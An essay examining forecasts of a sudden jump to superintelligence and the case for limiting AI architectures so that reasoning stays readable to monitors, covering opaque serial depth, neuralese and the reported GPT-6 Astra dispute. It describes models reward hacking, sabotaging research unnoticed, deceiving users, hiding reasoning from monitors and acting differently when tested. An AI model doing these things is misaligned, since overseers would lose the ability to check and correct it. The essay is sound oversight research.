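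The essay supports some of these premises much better than others:

| Premise | Support in the essay |
|---|---|
| The cortex is a fairly uniform learning algorithm | A short description; Byrnes falls back on the whole brain for readers who disagree |
| The plan for it is fairly simple | An argument from the genome and from human evolution |
| Nobody has discovered it | An argument from the conflicting theories and weak simulations |
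| Language models will never become superintelligent | None; he states it as a belief he won't argue for |
| Training would take a thousandth of the computation used in 2022 | None; he refers readers to an earlier essay |
| 0 to 30 person-years separate an impressive system from a superintelligent one | Several arguments for "very little", but the number is a guess |

Byrnes's figures for computation are roughly consistent. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre processor. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, ten of them would need two million seconds, or 23 days, compared with his guess of "maybe a couple weeks". One commenter on the essay put the price of 3 × 10²³ operations at about $200,000 in 2025, so a run of this size would have cost around $13,000.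 Tens of thousands of groups could afford that, which makes Byrnes pessimistic about regulation.

### How much does the brain prove?

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters, which takes two bits to store, so the genome holds at most about 750 megabytes. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, over 450 times as much. The genome is too small to hold the equivalent of GPT-3's weights, so a large part of what adults know must come from learning. This partly answers the objection that evolution had already trained the brain before birth.

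But 750 megabytes leaves a lot of room for a learning algorithm. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, estimated that a 30-page guide could convey the simple core of modern language models. That is about 90 kilobytes of text, so the genome could hold thousands of such guides. Developers also needed many years of research to get from that core to today's systems. Another commenter imagined that the brain depends on 20 separate innovations, each hard to find, and noted that the genome could easily hold them all.

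The blog post *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* uses the same facts to argue that today's AI designs are crude, because they contain far fewer carefully optimised decisions than the brain's design. It also suggests that evolution optimised us to learn from few examples, among other things. If this is right, AI could gain a lot from imitating the brain, but researchers would have to find a great many details one after another.

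Evolution also makes it harder to estimate how much computation human-level AI needs. One commenter uses a human lifetime of thought, which they put at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, as one guide. Another replied that evolution drew on far more experience than any single lifetime, so the true figure could be much closer to the total computation of evolution. The first agreed to give both estimates some weight, but gave less to evolution because it searches so inefficiently. Byrnes's figure is about a fifteenth of even the lifetime estimate. If evolution did some of the work, researchers must repeat it, either through insight or with computation that his figure leaves out.

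Natural selection mostly keeps changes that help at once, so one commenter argued that each of the brain's components should have been useful on its own, and that a partial copy of the brain should partly work. Another replied that engineers may copy the parts in a different order from the one in which they evolved. Engineers developed the modern steam engine step by step from cruder ones, but a copy of it might not run until the last piece is in place. Rats might already have all the essential parts, in which case researchers who understood a rat's brain would only need to build a bigger one.

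Researchers may already have found what matters in the cortex. One critic of the essay cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If so, people's advantage over language models would come from something else, such as other parts of the brain or a different kind of experience, and developers could add that to existing models bit by bit. Byrnes instead thinks that the cortex is the missing part and that developers already use whatever else in the brain is useful to them.

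The brain proves that a physical system can learn a great deal from little data. It is much weaker evidence that the method for doing so is simple, and none of these arguments show that such a method would run on a few graphics processors.

### Could language models get there first?

If language models became superintelligent by themselves, a later discovery about the brain would matter much less. In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes explained why he doesn't expect them to. His thought experiment puts millions of language models in a sealed box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new human text. He doubts that they would develop science from nothing, as people did, because their lasting knowledge is in their weights and new ideas exist only in the context. A model might invent a new mathematical concept, he said, but it couldn't spend months getting used to the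 concept and then build others on it.

As a more practical test, he imagined spending a year inventing a strange programming language and publishing nothing about it. He thought he would then write code in it better than a coding agent could. He was less sure what effects these limits would have. He had stopped saying that language models would "plateau", because they could keep improving at some things while never matching people at others. He also admitted that they had become more capable than he would have guessed.

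The fast rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against a strong version of Byrnes's claim, because the models had to work out unfamiliar games. But the games are too short to test whether a model can keep building new concepts on earlier ones for a year. Byrnes's interviewer suggested closing that gap with written notes and a new training run every few days. Byrnes has argued elsewhere that a model trained on its own conclusions would also lock in its mistakes and gradually get worse. This should be less of a problem where experiments or proof checkers can catch the mistakes.

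Language models might also find the new design themselves, though so far systems such as ASI-Arch have found only small improvements to known designs. Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools, comparable to a search engine or a programming library, and says the period after the discovery would worry him whoever made it. But the jump would be smaller if language models made the discovery, because models able to invent a new paradigm would already have transformed much other research.

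### Would the first versions be weak?

The best-known argument against a sudden jump comes from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that people usually learn to build a slightly worse version of something before they can build the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world. He therefore expected the world economy to double over some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubled within a single year.

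Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of foom, answered Christiano in an exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agreed that a worse version nearly always comes first, but disputed that it has nearly the same effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none was a slower aeroplane that also flew. The first nuclear reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did so. Chimpanzees, by his estimate, have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of our impact.

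Christiano's explanation is that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, while AI developers try to make useful systems at every stage. Things people work to improve usually improve steadily. Yudkowsky replied that a few genetic changes had still produced a far more general mind, so there must be designs for which small changes have that effect. That is a fair point about what is possible, but the human example is less sudden than it looks. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without science, and most of our present impact depends on knowledge that they and their descendants built up. Christiano doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's view. The essayist Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

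Greenblatt applies Christiano's argument to Byrnes's forecast. He expects early versions to need perhaps a thousand times as much computation as the brain to match top experts. Companies would run them on very large clusters and combine them with language models. A less efficient system would therefore be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

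Byrnes gives two main reasons for expecting a shorter interval. First, language models learned quickly from human text, but he thinks human knowledge limits how far imitation can take them. A brain-like system would have to reach human understanding on its own, and whatever got it that far should take it further. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself and found it hardest to reach the level of a skilled human. Second, he expects prototypes to attract little attention until they can do something that language models can't, and by then most of the work will be done.

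Go is a mixed example. Greenblatt notes that one version of AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training, which is less than a threefold increase in computation. But he estimates that going from a skilled amateur to a strongly superhuman player takes 30 to 300 times as much computation if developers tune the program properly at each stage. Earlier Go programs took years to progress through the human range. If Byrnes is right about computation, even a factor of 300 would cause little delay, since 300 × 2 × 10²² is 6 × 10²⁴, less than a third of what GPT-4 took. The same factor would matter a great deal if the first versions already needed a whole data centre.

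The disagreement therefore depends largely on how fast researchers can make a new kind of system efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that they usually get close to the limit of efficiency soon after the main idea is found. Excluding the gains from the transformer itself with well-chosen settings, Byrnes thinks better core algorithms improved training efficiency less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year.

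His example is nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, roughly a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests, without having checked it in detail, that this reduction could be the product of four factors: 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software suited to the hardware, and 8 for better data. He argues that a brain-like system would rely much less on collected data, and that its small training runs would let researchers test changes quickly.

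Byrnes says he wrote the piece quickly and is not an expert on training language models. His narrow definition of a core algorithm also leaves out reasoning training, which brought a large improvement. Language models kept gaining new abilities for years after the transformer appeared, even if the core algorithm hardly changed, which supports Greenblatt's expectation that capabilities would rise over a longer period. Outside games, we have no comparable history for a system that learns without imitating people.

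### How often does technology jump?

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with very large profits at stake. But he lists ideas that people could arguably have had much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and points out that nobody has yet proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize. Suitcases are a weak comparison, because few people were looking for a better suitcase, while many are looking for better AI. According to Transformer, LeCun and others have worked for decades on designs loosely inspired by the brain. Their lack of a decisive success suggests that a far better design is hard to find, if it exists.

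*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), a historical study by the research group AI Impacts, offers a broader comparison. It measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a machine's performance has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump counts as 95 years.

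Of the 38 trends in the study, 12 (32%) had at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress. Ten events caused all of these jumps. Nuclear weapons brought roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive, although they were not clearly an advance in energy per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph cable brought over 2,000 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean.

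The 32% is too high an estimate for an ordinary technology. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers started from around ninety suggestions and chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Some of the trends cover several centuries. The average trend had only a 0.1% chance of such a jump per year, or about 2.5% over 25 years. A separate post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, looked for big jumps in a list of other technologies. An AI Impacts researcher commented that the group had already examined eight of these technologies and confirmed big jumps in three. The post had marked nearly all eight as plausible big jumps.

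There is little evidence of jumps this large in AI itself. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the deep learning boom, wasn't such a jump either, though that comparison used only two earlier years of results.

But a ten-year threshold is very high for a field that moves as fast as AI. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a ten-year jump requires a 59,000-fold gain, and a hundred-year jump requires a gain of about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Even Byrnes's factor of 1,000 would not count as a jump in a study like this. The historical record is good evidence against a hundred-year jump in AI, but it is little help in judging the chance of jumps of three to six years, which would be sudden enough to matter.

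### A rule for waiting times

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) responds to the view that human-level AI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so by this rule we should expect to wait about nine more years for an equally important advance.

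The rule also gives probabilities, if we assume that the present is a random moment in the interval between two advances. With T years since the last advance, the chance of another within the next x years is:

P = x / (T + x)

For T = 9, the chance is 3/12 = 25% within three years and 50% within nine. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010, so the chance of an equally important advance reaches 25% in a little over five years.

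We can test the rule on his list of landmarks. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network with several layers), the rule would have given a 50% chance of another such advance by 1985. The next on the list, deep learning, came in 2010. In 2013, three years after deep learning, the rule would have given a 50% chance of another advance by 2016. The transformer came in 2017.

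Single misses like the first don't refute the rule, and no list of dates could. In any completed interval between advances, the next advance comes within a third of the time already elapsed only during the last quarter of the interval. If we forecast a 25% chance of this throughout the interval, it therefore happens exactly 25% of the time, whether the interval lasted seven years or forty-three. The rule gives the forecast to make if we know only the elapsed time, and it isn't specific to AI.

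The answer also changes with the choice of earlier advance:

| What we are waiting for | Years elapsed by 2026 | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advance like chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 60% | 93% |
| An advance like the transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 74% |
| An advance like deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 61% |
| A brain-like core that nobody has found since research on neural networks began in the 1950s | About 70 | 4% | 26% |

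By this rule, the discovery Byrnes expects has about a one-in-four chance of coming within 25 years, but Byrnes thinks it will probably come by then. Alexander thinks the rule's waiting times are too long, because the number of AI researchers is growing very fast and AI systems will soon add to it.

A 25% chance of an advance like the transformer within three years seems reasonable. Alexander's list has four advances of that size or larger in about 70 years. If such advances happen at random but at a steady average rate, that implies a 16% chance within three years. Two of the four came in the 16 years since 2010, and that rate implies 31%.

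A new design could be as valuable as the transformer and still leave continual learning unsolved, so it might not be the advance that human-level AI needs. Alexander moves quickly from "as big as the transformer" to the missing paradigm itself, but his 25% is better read as the chance of another large improvement.

He doesn't expect such an improvement to bring a sudden jump. As long as language models keep getting better with scale, companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm. If progress stalled, they would spend a few months trying existing proposals, and scaling would then continue from where it stopped, at about the same rate.

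This is a plausible account of what large companies would do, but Byrnes expects the discovery to come from researchers working with small models, who don't need to wait for progress to stall. A breakthrough can also change the rate of later progress. AI Impacts found that a new superconducting material discovered in 1987 raised the highest temperature at which any material superconducts by as much as 140 years of progress at the previous rate. The rate of improvement also rose, from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Similarly, the transformer gained more from added computation than the LSTM had.

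### How many years is a discovery worth?

We can convert any gain in efficiency into years of ordinary progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then after y years they are 3^y times as efficient. A discovery with a gain of g is worth the number of years at which 3^y = g:

y = ln g / ln 3

If progress triples efficiency each year, the central estimate of the transformer's gain, 7.2-fold, equals 1.8 years of progress, and a 1,000-fold gain equals 6.3 years. Several published estimates, including Epoch AI's, are close to tripling. Byrnes disputes them, and his own estimate of 30% a year for core algorithms would make the same discovery worth far more years. At the estimated rate of thirtyfold a year for all sources of progress combined, the discovery would be worth fewer years.

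| Gain | Core algorithms only, 1.3 times a year | All algorithms, 3 times a year | Everything combined, 30 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 (central estimate for the transformer) | 7.5 years | 1.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 77 (extrapolated estimate for the transformer) | 17 years | 4.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 1,000 | 26 years | 6.3 years | 2.0 years |

Another advance as large as the transformer would thus bring the best AI systems forward by between seven months and a little over a year. A 1,000-fold gain would be a sudden jump in algorithms, but at the combined rate it would equal only about two years of overall progress. A discovery would need a 27,000-fold gain to bring AI forward by three years.

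An efficiency gain of 1,000 times is too low for Byrnes's forecast. That figure compares the new system's training with GPT-4's, but the new system would be able to do much more than GPT-4. The gain over a language model of equal ability would be larger, and it would have no finite value if language models can never reach that ability. In that case, most of the jump would consist of new abilities, which an efficiency calculation can't measure.

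The formula also helps compare Byrnes with Greenblatt. If the first brain-like systems are 1,000 times less efficient than the brain and researchers improve them at the usual rate of threefold a year, closing the gap takes 6.3 years, and people would see the systems improving throughout. If one insight removes nearly all of the inefficiency, the same thousandfold gain comes at once. We can't tell which will happen from the brain's efficiency, because it shows only how far the systems could improve.

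### Data centres that already exist

Alexander notes that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. Today's largest companies have already built the data centres, so any of them could quickly provide enough computation to train a very large model with a promising new design.

A company whose cluster can repeat GPT-4's training in 90 days could repeat GPT-2's in about 12 minutes, because GPT-4 took some 11,000 times as much computation. A run of 2 × 10²² operations, Byrnes's figure for a human-level system, would take about two hours. If the work divided perfectly among the processors, the company could try 350 versions in a month. A design whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did, could also show most of that advantage in its first large run, without waiting for budgets to grow.

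Large clusters would also make inefficient prototypes useful sooner. A brain-like system that needed 1,000 times Byrnes's figure would take 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which a leading company could already perform in 2022. So Greenblatt is reasonable to expect that the new paradigm would first work at very large scale, if the people who discover it have access to such a cluster or tell someone who does. In that case, overseers might get some warning from an inefficient early version, but less time to react once researchers knew how to improve it.

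Existing hardware may suit a new design badly. For example, a network that must take many steps in strict order would leave graphics processors mostly idle. Adding processors would then let researchers run more experiments at once, but would not make any single training run faster. A system that learns by acting would also need environments to practise in, and the text that companies have collected for language models might be of little use to it.

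A design that suits the hardware can already be scaled up quickly. Moonshot tested Kimi Delta Attention in 2025 and used it in a model almost sixty times as large in 2026. The mechanism replaced only part of a familiar design, so a new paradigm would probably take longer, but it might well take less than the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT.

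## Why would limiting an architecture help people oversee it?

Overseers are the people who check an AI system and can stop it, along with the tools and weaker models they trust. If a company can scale up a new design within months, overseers have little time to learn how to check it. Some designs would also take away the written reasoning that overseers now read, and proposals to limit architectures mostly aim to prevent losing that reasoning.

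### Why long reasoning ends up in text

A model trying to sabotage a research project without anyone noticing would have to work out which results matter, who checks them and how to answer questions, and each decision would depend on earlier ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of the most severe risks from AI probably involve planning of this kind, and that a transformer can't do enough of it without writing out its reasoning. Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and elsewhere wrote this position paper, and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it.

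The limit exists because information never moves from a later layer back to an earlier one during a forward pass. Values move from each layer to the next, and attention carries them from earlier positions in the text to later ones. They can return to the first layer only through the token that the pass produces. In a model with 100 layers, any chain of more than 100 dependent layer computations must therefore pass through at least one written token.

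Language models learn during pretraining to use words as people do, and they mostly keep doing so when they reason, though those tokens could in principle carry meanings that only the model can decode. A transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory for hard tasks, and by default people can understand what it writes there. Korbak and colleagues call this combination the "externalized reasoning property".

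A monitor, usually another language model, can read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of bad intent, so that the company can block or review the model's next action. This already works to some extent. Models that cheated during training by exploiting flaws in how developers scored them often wrote down what they were doing, with phrases like "Let's hack".

Korbak and colleagues don't know how many of these models had to write out their reasoning and how many only tended to. Further training can remove that tendency, but it can't add layers to a transformer. The argument for limiting architectures therefore depends on tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. A design that could carry out long reasoning internally wouldn't need a chain of thought, though it might still produce one.

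It is uncertain how many steps a dangerous plan takes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites a result from complexity theory about a standard class of planning problems, in which an agent chooses a series of actions whose results are partly random. If widely believed conjectures are true, low-depth circuits can't solve all such problems. Like the theorem about the five cups, this result applies to problems of unlimited size, but a particular harmful plan may be short. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, especially once people trust AI systems with important work.

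### Opaque serial depth

We could measure how much a model can do between written tokens by counting its layers, but designers disagree about what a layer is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, instead break the network down into elementary operations with at most two inputs each, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The depth of a network that computes the function f is

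Depth(f) = the minimum, over all circuits C that compute f, of the longest path through C

Taking the minimum depth means that inefficient programming doesn't increase the result. The definition also limits the size of the circuits, because otherwise a huge table of precomputed answers could replace any computation. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one interpretable point and the next. In an ordinary language model, every token counts as interpretable, so the count restarts at each one.

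We can count the depth of a small network by hand. A unit that multiplies four inputs by four weights, adds the products and applies an activation function takes four steps. The multiplications happen at the same time and count as one step, adding four numbers in pairs takes two, and the activation function takes one. A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The first hidden layer takes only two steps because each unit has a single input and so has nothing to add, and the output takes three because it has no activation function.

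Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably infeasible, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out such bounds for Google's open Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | At the longest text the model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8·log₂ T | 4,490 |
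| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10·log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16·log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20·log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the bound. Transformers can therefore become much larger and read much longer texts without becoming able to do much more hidden step-by-step reasoning.

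The calculated depth depends far more on what we treat as interpretable. Google's DiffusionGemma revises a block of text in up to 48 rounds instead of writing one token after another, and it passes internal numbers from round to round along with the draft. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on its depth of 23,571 if people can interpret what passes between rounds and 608,016 if they can't. The bound for the corresponding ordinary model is 21,235, so DiffusionGemma's is either about the same or 28.6 times as high. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would reduce the higher figure to about a third.

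In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a rule for settling such cases before training starts. A model's intermediate output counts as interpretable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, virtually every token in it has a meaning from that training, and developers haven't turned the tokens into a code for something else. An earlier version of the paper classes DiffusionGemma as deep because its internal numbers fail this test.

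### Three ways to use 100 layers

An invented example shows how much a model's design affects the length of its longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through text, measured in layers. Three models have 100 layers each. The first uses every layer once per token. The second runs 20 of its layers eight times and the other 80 once. The third uses every layer once, but for 1,000 positions it feeds the final vector into the first layer at the next position instead of picking a token.

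The last column converts layers into elementary steps. Redwood Research estimates the depth of a standard transformer as the number of layers times (4·log₂ d + log₂ T + 17), where d is the length of the vectors, T is the number of tokens in the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. For vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, that is 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps per layer.

| Design | Longest chain without text, in layers | Approximate depth in elementary steps |
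|---|---|---|
| 100 layers used once | 100 | 8,600 |
| 20 of the 100 layers looped eight times | 80 + 20 × 8 = 240 | 20,640 |
| Internal values fed forward across 1,000 positions | 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 | 8.6 million |

By Redwood's measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. The looped model would be slightly deeper than that, and the model that feeds its values forward would be about 500 times as deep. Yet this third model does roughly the same amount of computation at each position as the first, and differs only in passing a vector to the next position instead of a token.

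An internal vector can carry far more information than a token. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each token it writes conveys at most 16 bits. The smallest GPT-2 uses internal vectors of 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number. The forum post *Reflections on Neuralese* describes how researchers trained this model to take its own vectors back as input. It then needed between a third and a tenth as many reasoning steps for roughly the same performance. If that reduction held in large models, companies would have a strong commercial reason to give up readable reasoning.

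Some real designs fall between these cases. Redwood Research counts only a moderate increase in depth for recurrent layers such as those in Kimi K3, whose updates a computer can combine in pairs. Looping can also add more depth than the table suggests. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, another forum post, considers a looped model that runs up to ten loops per token but has room to store the results of only five. The sixth loop overwrites the first loop's result, so the first loop on the next token can read what the sixth loop stored. The hidden chain can then grow with every token, even though each token gets at most ten loops.

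### What researchers have asked of developers

Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers test how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They did not call for a ban on any architecture, but said that a developer considering one without a readable chain of thought should weigh whether to go ahead and, if it releases the model, explain the decision in the safety documentation. They also asked researchers to study hybrids that keep some reasoning visible. They warned against committing unconditionally to the current form of chain of thought, because training a model's reasoning directly might make the model safer.

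*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, goes a little further. It recommends that, until other methods offer similar insight, developers prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning, all else equal. That condition leaves a company free to decide that a more capable model is worth losing some of that insight.

*Loss of Oversight* (2026), a UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, looks beyond the chain of thought. Drawing on interviews with 25 experts, it identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse and concludes that it probably will get worse unless developers act. Today's systems reason in readable text, and they also store memories and exchange messages as text, but the report argues that these features may not last. It recommends preserving text-based reasoning and memory where possible, and keeping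 logs detailed enough to investigate what a model did. In a summary of the report, Taylor adds that risk assessments should forecast whether such features will last, since a safety argument may depend on one that the next model lacks.

In UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the experts disagreed about how likely the worst case is and about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning. Several of the other threats have little to do with architecture. For example, models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and a limit on depth wouldn't stop that.

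### Memories and messages stored as numbers

Many AI agents keep notes between sessions as text that an overseer can read. An agent could instead save some of its internal vectors and load them next time. If our 100-layer model did this in 1,000 sessions, each building on the last, the final result could depend on a chain of 100,000 layers with no text in between. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that neither the number of layers nor the length of text puts an upper limit on opaque serial depth in this case, because it keeps rising with use.

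This conflicts with continual learning, which critics of today's language models want. Lasting changes to a model's weights are no easier to read than saved vectors. Redwood Research counts weight updates that a model uses during a task as added depth, but not ordinary training between tasks. A company could therefore retrain its model every night without increasing its measured depth, but overseers would still have to find out what the model had learned.

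Groups of agents can also exchange internal values instead of text. The group's opaque serial depth captures some of this exchange but can miss much of it. Suppose two 100-layer models run side by side and each can attend to the other's stored keys and values. What one model computes in layer 40 can affect the other only from about layer 41 onwards, so the longest chain stays at roughly 100 layers. Yet the models could exchange millions of numbers that nobody can read. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recognises this weakness and asks companies to disclose how their agents communicate as well as how deep they are.

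### Does the text show what drove the answer?

A chain of thought can leave out the real reason for an answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could solve mathematical problems in 11 languages when given only part of their own reasoning. Often they could, so at least some of the remaining text was unnecessary for the answer. A monitor reading that text might be following a calculation that the model had already finished internally.

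The effect was generally weaker on harder tests, as we would expect from the argument from depth. When a model can do a task within its layers, the text it writes may contribute little to the answer, but when it can't, it has to use the text. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, scored reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed for the answer). They concluded that current models are typically monitorable on tasks that require a chain of thought, though their scores don't account for models that behave strategically. In other studies that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, models struggled to evade monitors on such tasks, but more capable models may succeed.

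This reply answers only part of the objection. Because the number of layers is limited, some of the information behind a hard answer must pass through the text, but the incriminating part may not. The sabotaging model might have to write out a long technical calculation, for example, but need only a few layers to decide to misuse the result. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety.

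Training can also make the text harder to read, even if the architecture stays the same. Rewarding a model only for correct final answers does nothing to keep its reasoning in ordinary English. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately exclude readability from their measure, so a model whose chain of thought has turned into gibberish still counts as shallow. Limiting depth means a model still has to write out its reasoning, but developers would have to keep that reasoning readable by other means.

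### What a design permits and what a model does

Opaque serial depth is the longest hidden chain of operations that a design allows, and a trained model may use much less of it. In some of the cup-tracking experiments, models failed at problems that their architecture could have handled. A limit on depth could therefore rule out a useful and harmless design. The measure can also be misleadingly high. Redwood Research attributes the high figure for DeepSeek's V4-Pro to a flaw in its own definition, which counts long chains of operations that involve very little computation.

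The opposite error is more worrying. A better-trained model may fit more reasoning into the same number of layers, so fewer dangerous tasks will require written reasoning even if models never gain layers. Researchers can check for this by testing models on hard tasks without letting them write out any reasoning. Redwood suggests comparing how fast scores on these tests rise with how fast overall ability rises. If a new design raised the scores much more than past models would lead us to expect, it would probably be moving reasoning out of the text.

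The main advantage of depth is that a company can calculate it before training, from the planned architecture and training method. Tests of monitorability need a finished model, and by then the company has paid for the training and has a strong reason to release it. The test results also vary with the choice of tasks and how hard the testers try to bring out hidden abilities. Depth is simple enough that OpenAI's chief scientist used it to defend the architecture of GPT-6 Astra.

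Depth works best as a warning sign when the differences are large. A 60-layer model that runs all its layers twice is as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model, so it would be hard to justify forbidding one and allowing the other. The forum post *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* estimates that current reasoning models do at most about 500 major operations in sequence in one pass, and treats 100,000 without text as a clear break with current practice. A design that feeds its values forward over thousands of positions would exceed any reasonable limit. Moderate looping is a harder case. Redwood argues that even a doubling of depth is worth years of ordinary scaling, but we have little direct evidence of how much a doubling harms oversight.

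### Could overseers read the numbers instead?

If researchers could reliably translate a model's internal values, overseers wouldn't need a chain of thought. They might learn more, since they could also see the reasoning that today's models leave out of the chain of thought. Engels and colleagues could often work out what the numbers passing between DiffusionGemma's rounds represented, which is somewhat encouraging. Redwood Research doubts that such methods can fully replace written reasoning and expects them to become less effective as models grow.

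Interpretability methods can't yet replace written reasoning as a way to oversee models. Taylor says companies have started using simple probes, which test a model's internal values for a particular property, in some products. More advanced methods, which might explain a whole line of reasoning, remain experimental. The Frontier Model Forum also judges that interpretability doesn't yet provide as much insight as the chain of thought, so the Forum's condition for no longer preferring written reasoning hasn't been met.

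A translator also needs training data, and nobody has a collection of internal vectors with correct English translations. *Reflections on Neuralese* describes a workaround in which researchers trained a program to recover the situation that had produced an internal message. This can work when the models are cooperating with the researchers. But suppose a user asks a model for secure code, and the model either does the job honestly or plans to deceive the user. Both internal states arose from the same request, so the program would translate both as a request for secure code, and the overseer couldn't tell which the model was going to do.

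## What did the dispute over GPT-6 Astra's architecture show?

The public dispute over hidden reasoning in GPT-6 Astra began on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released the model. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, so some of its layers run several times before it writes a token. The article credited the technique with improving Astra and warned that Astra and similar models would reveal less of their thinking. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

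### What outsiders know about the design

The Information relied on one anonymous source who knew about Astra's development. According to the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the article compared the design to one that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025. It also said that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

A few hours later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's present frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses loops, and when Hashim's magazine asked for details, OpenAI referred it back to his post. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping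 so that the reasoning stays legible. But the post itself, which Raschka quotes at length, mentions depth and "architecture changes" but not loops.

| Claim about Astra's design | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth | The Information | One anonymous source |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki | OpenAI's own figure, which outsiders cannot check |
| OpenAI limited the loops to keep the reasoning legible | OpenAI researchers, according to Kahn | Their word, without a number of loops |
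| It very probably uses some form of looping | Raschka | The news report, earlier research and Pachocki's wording |
| It makes three or four loops | The author of *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* | A guess from Pachocki's statement |

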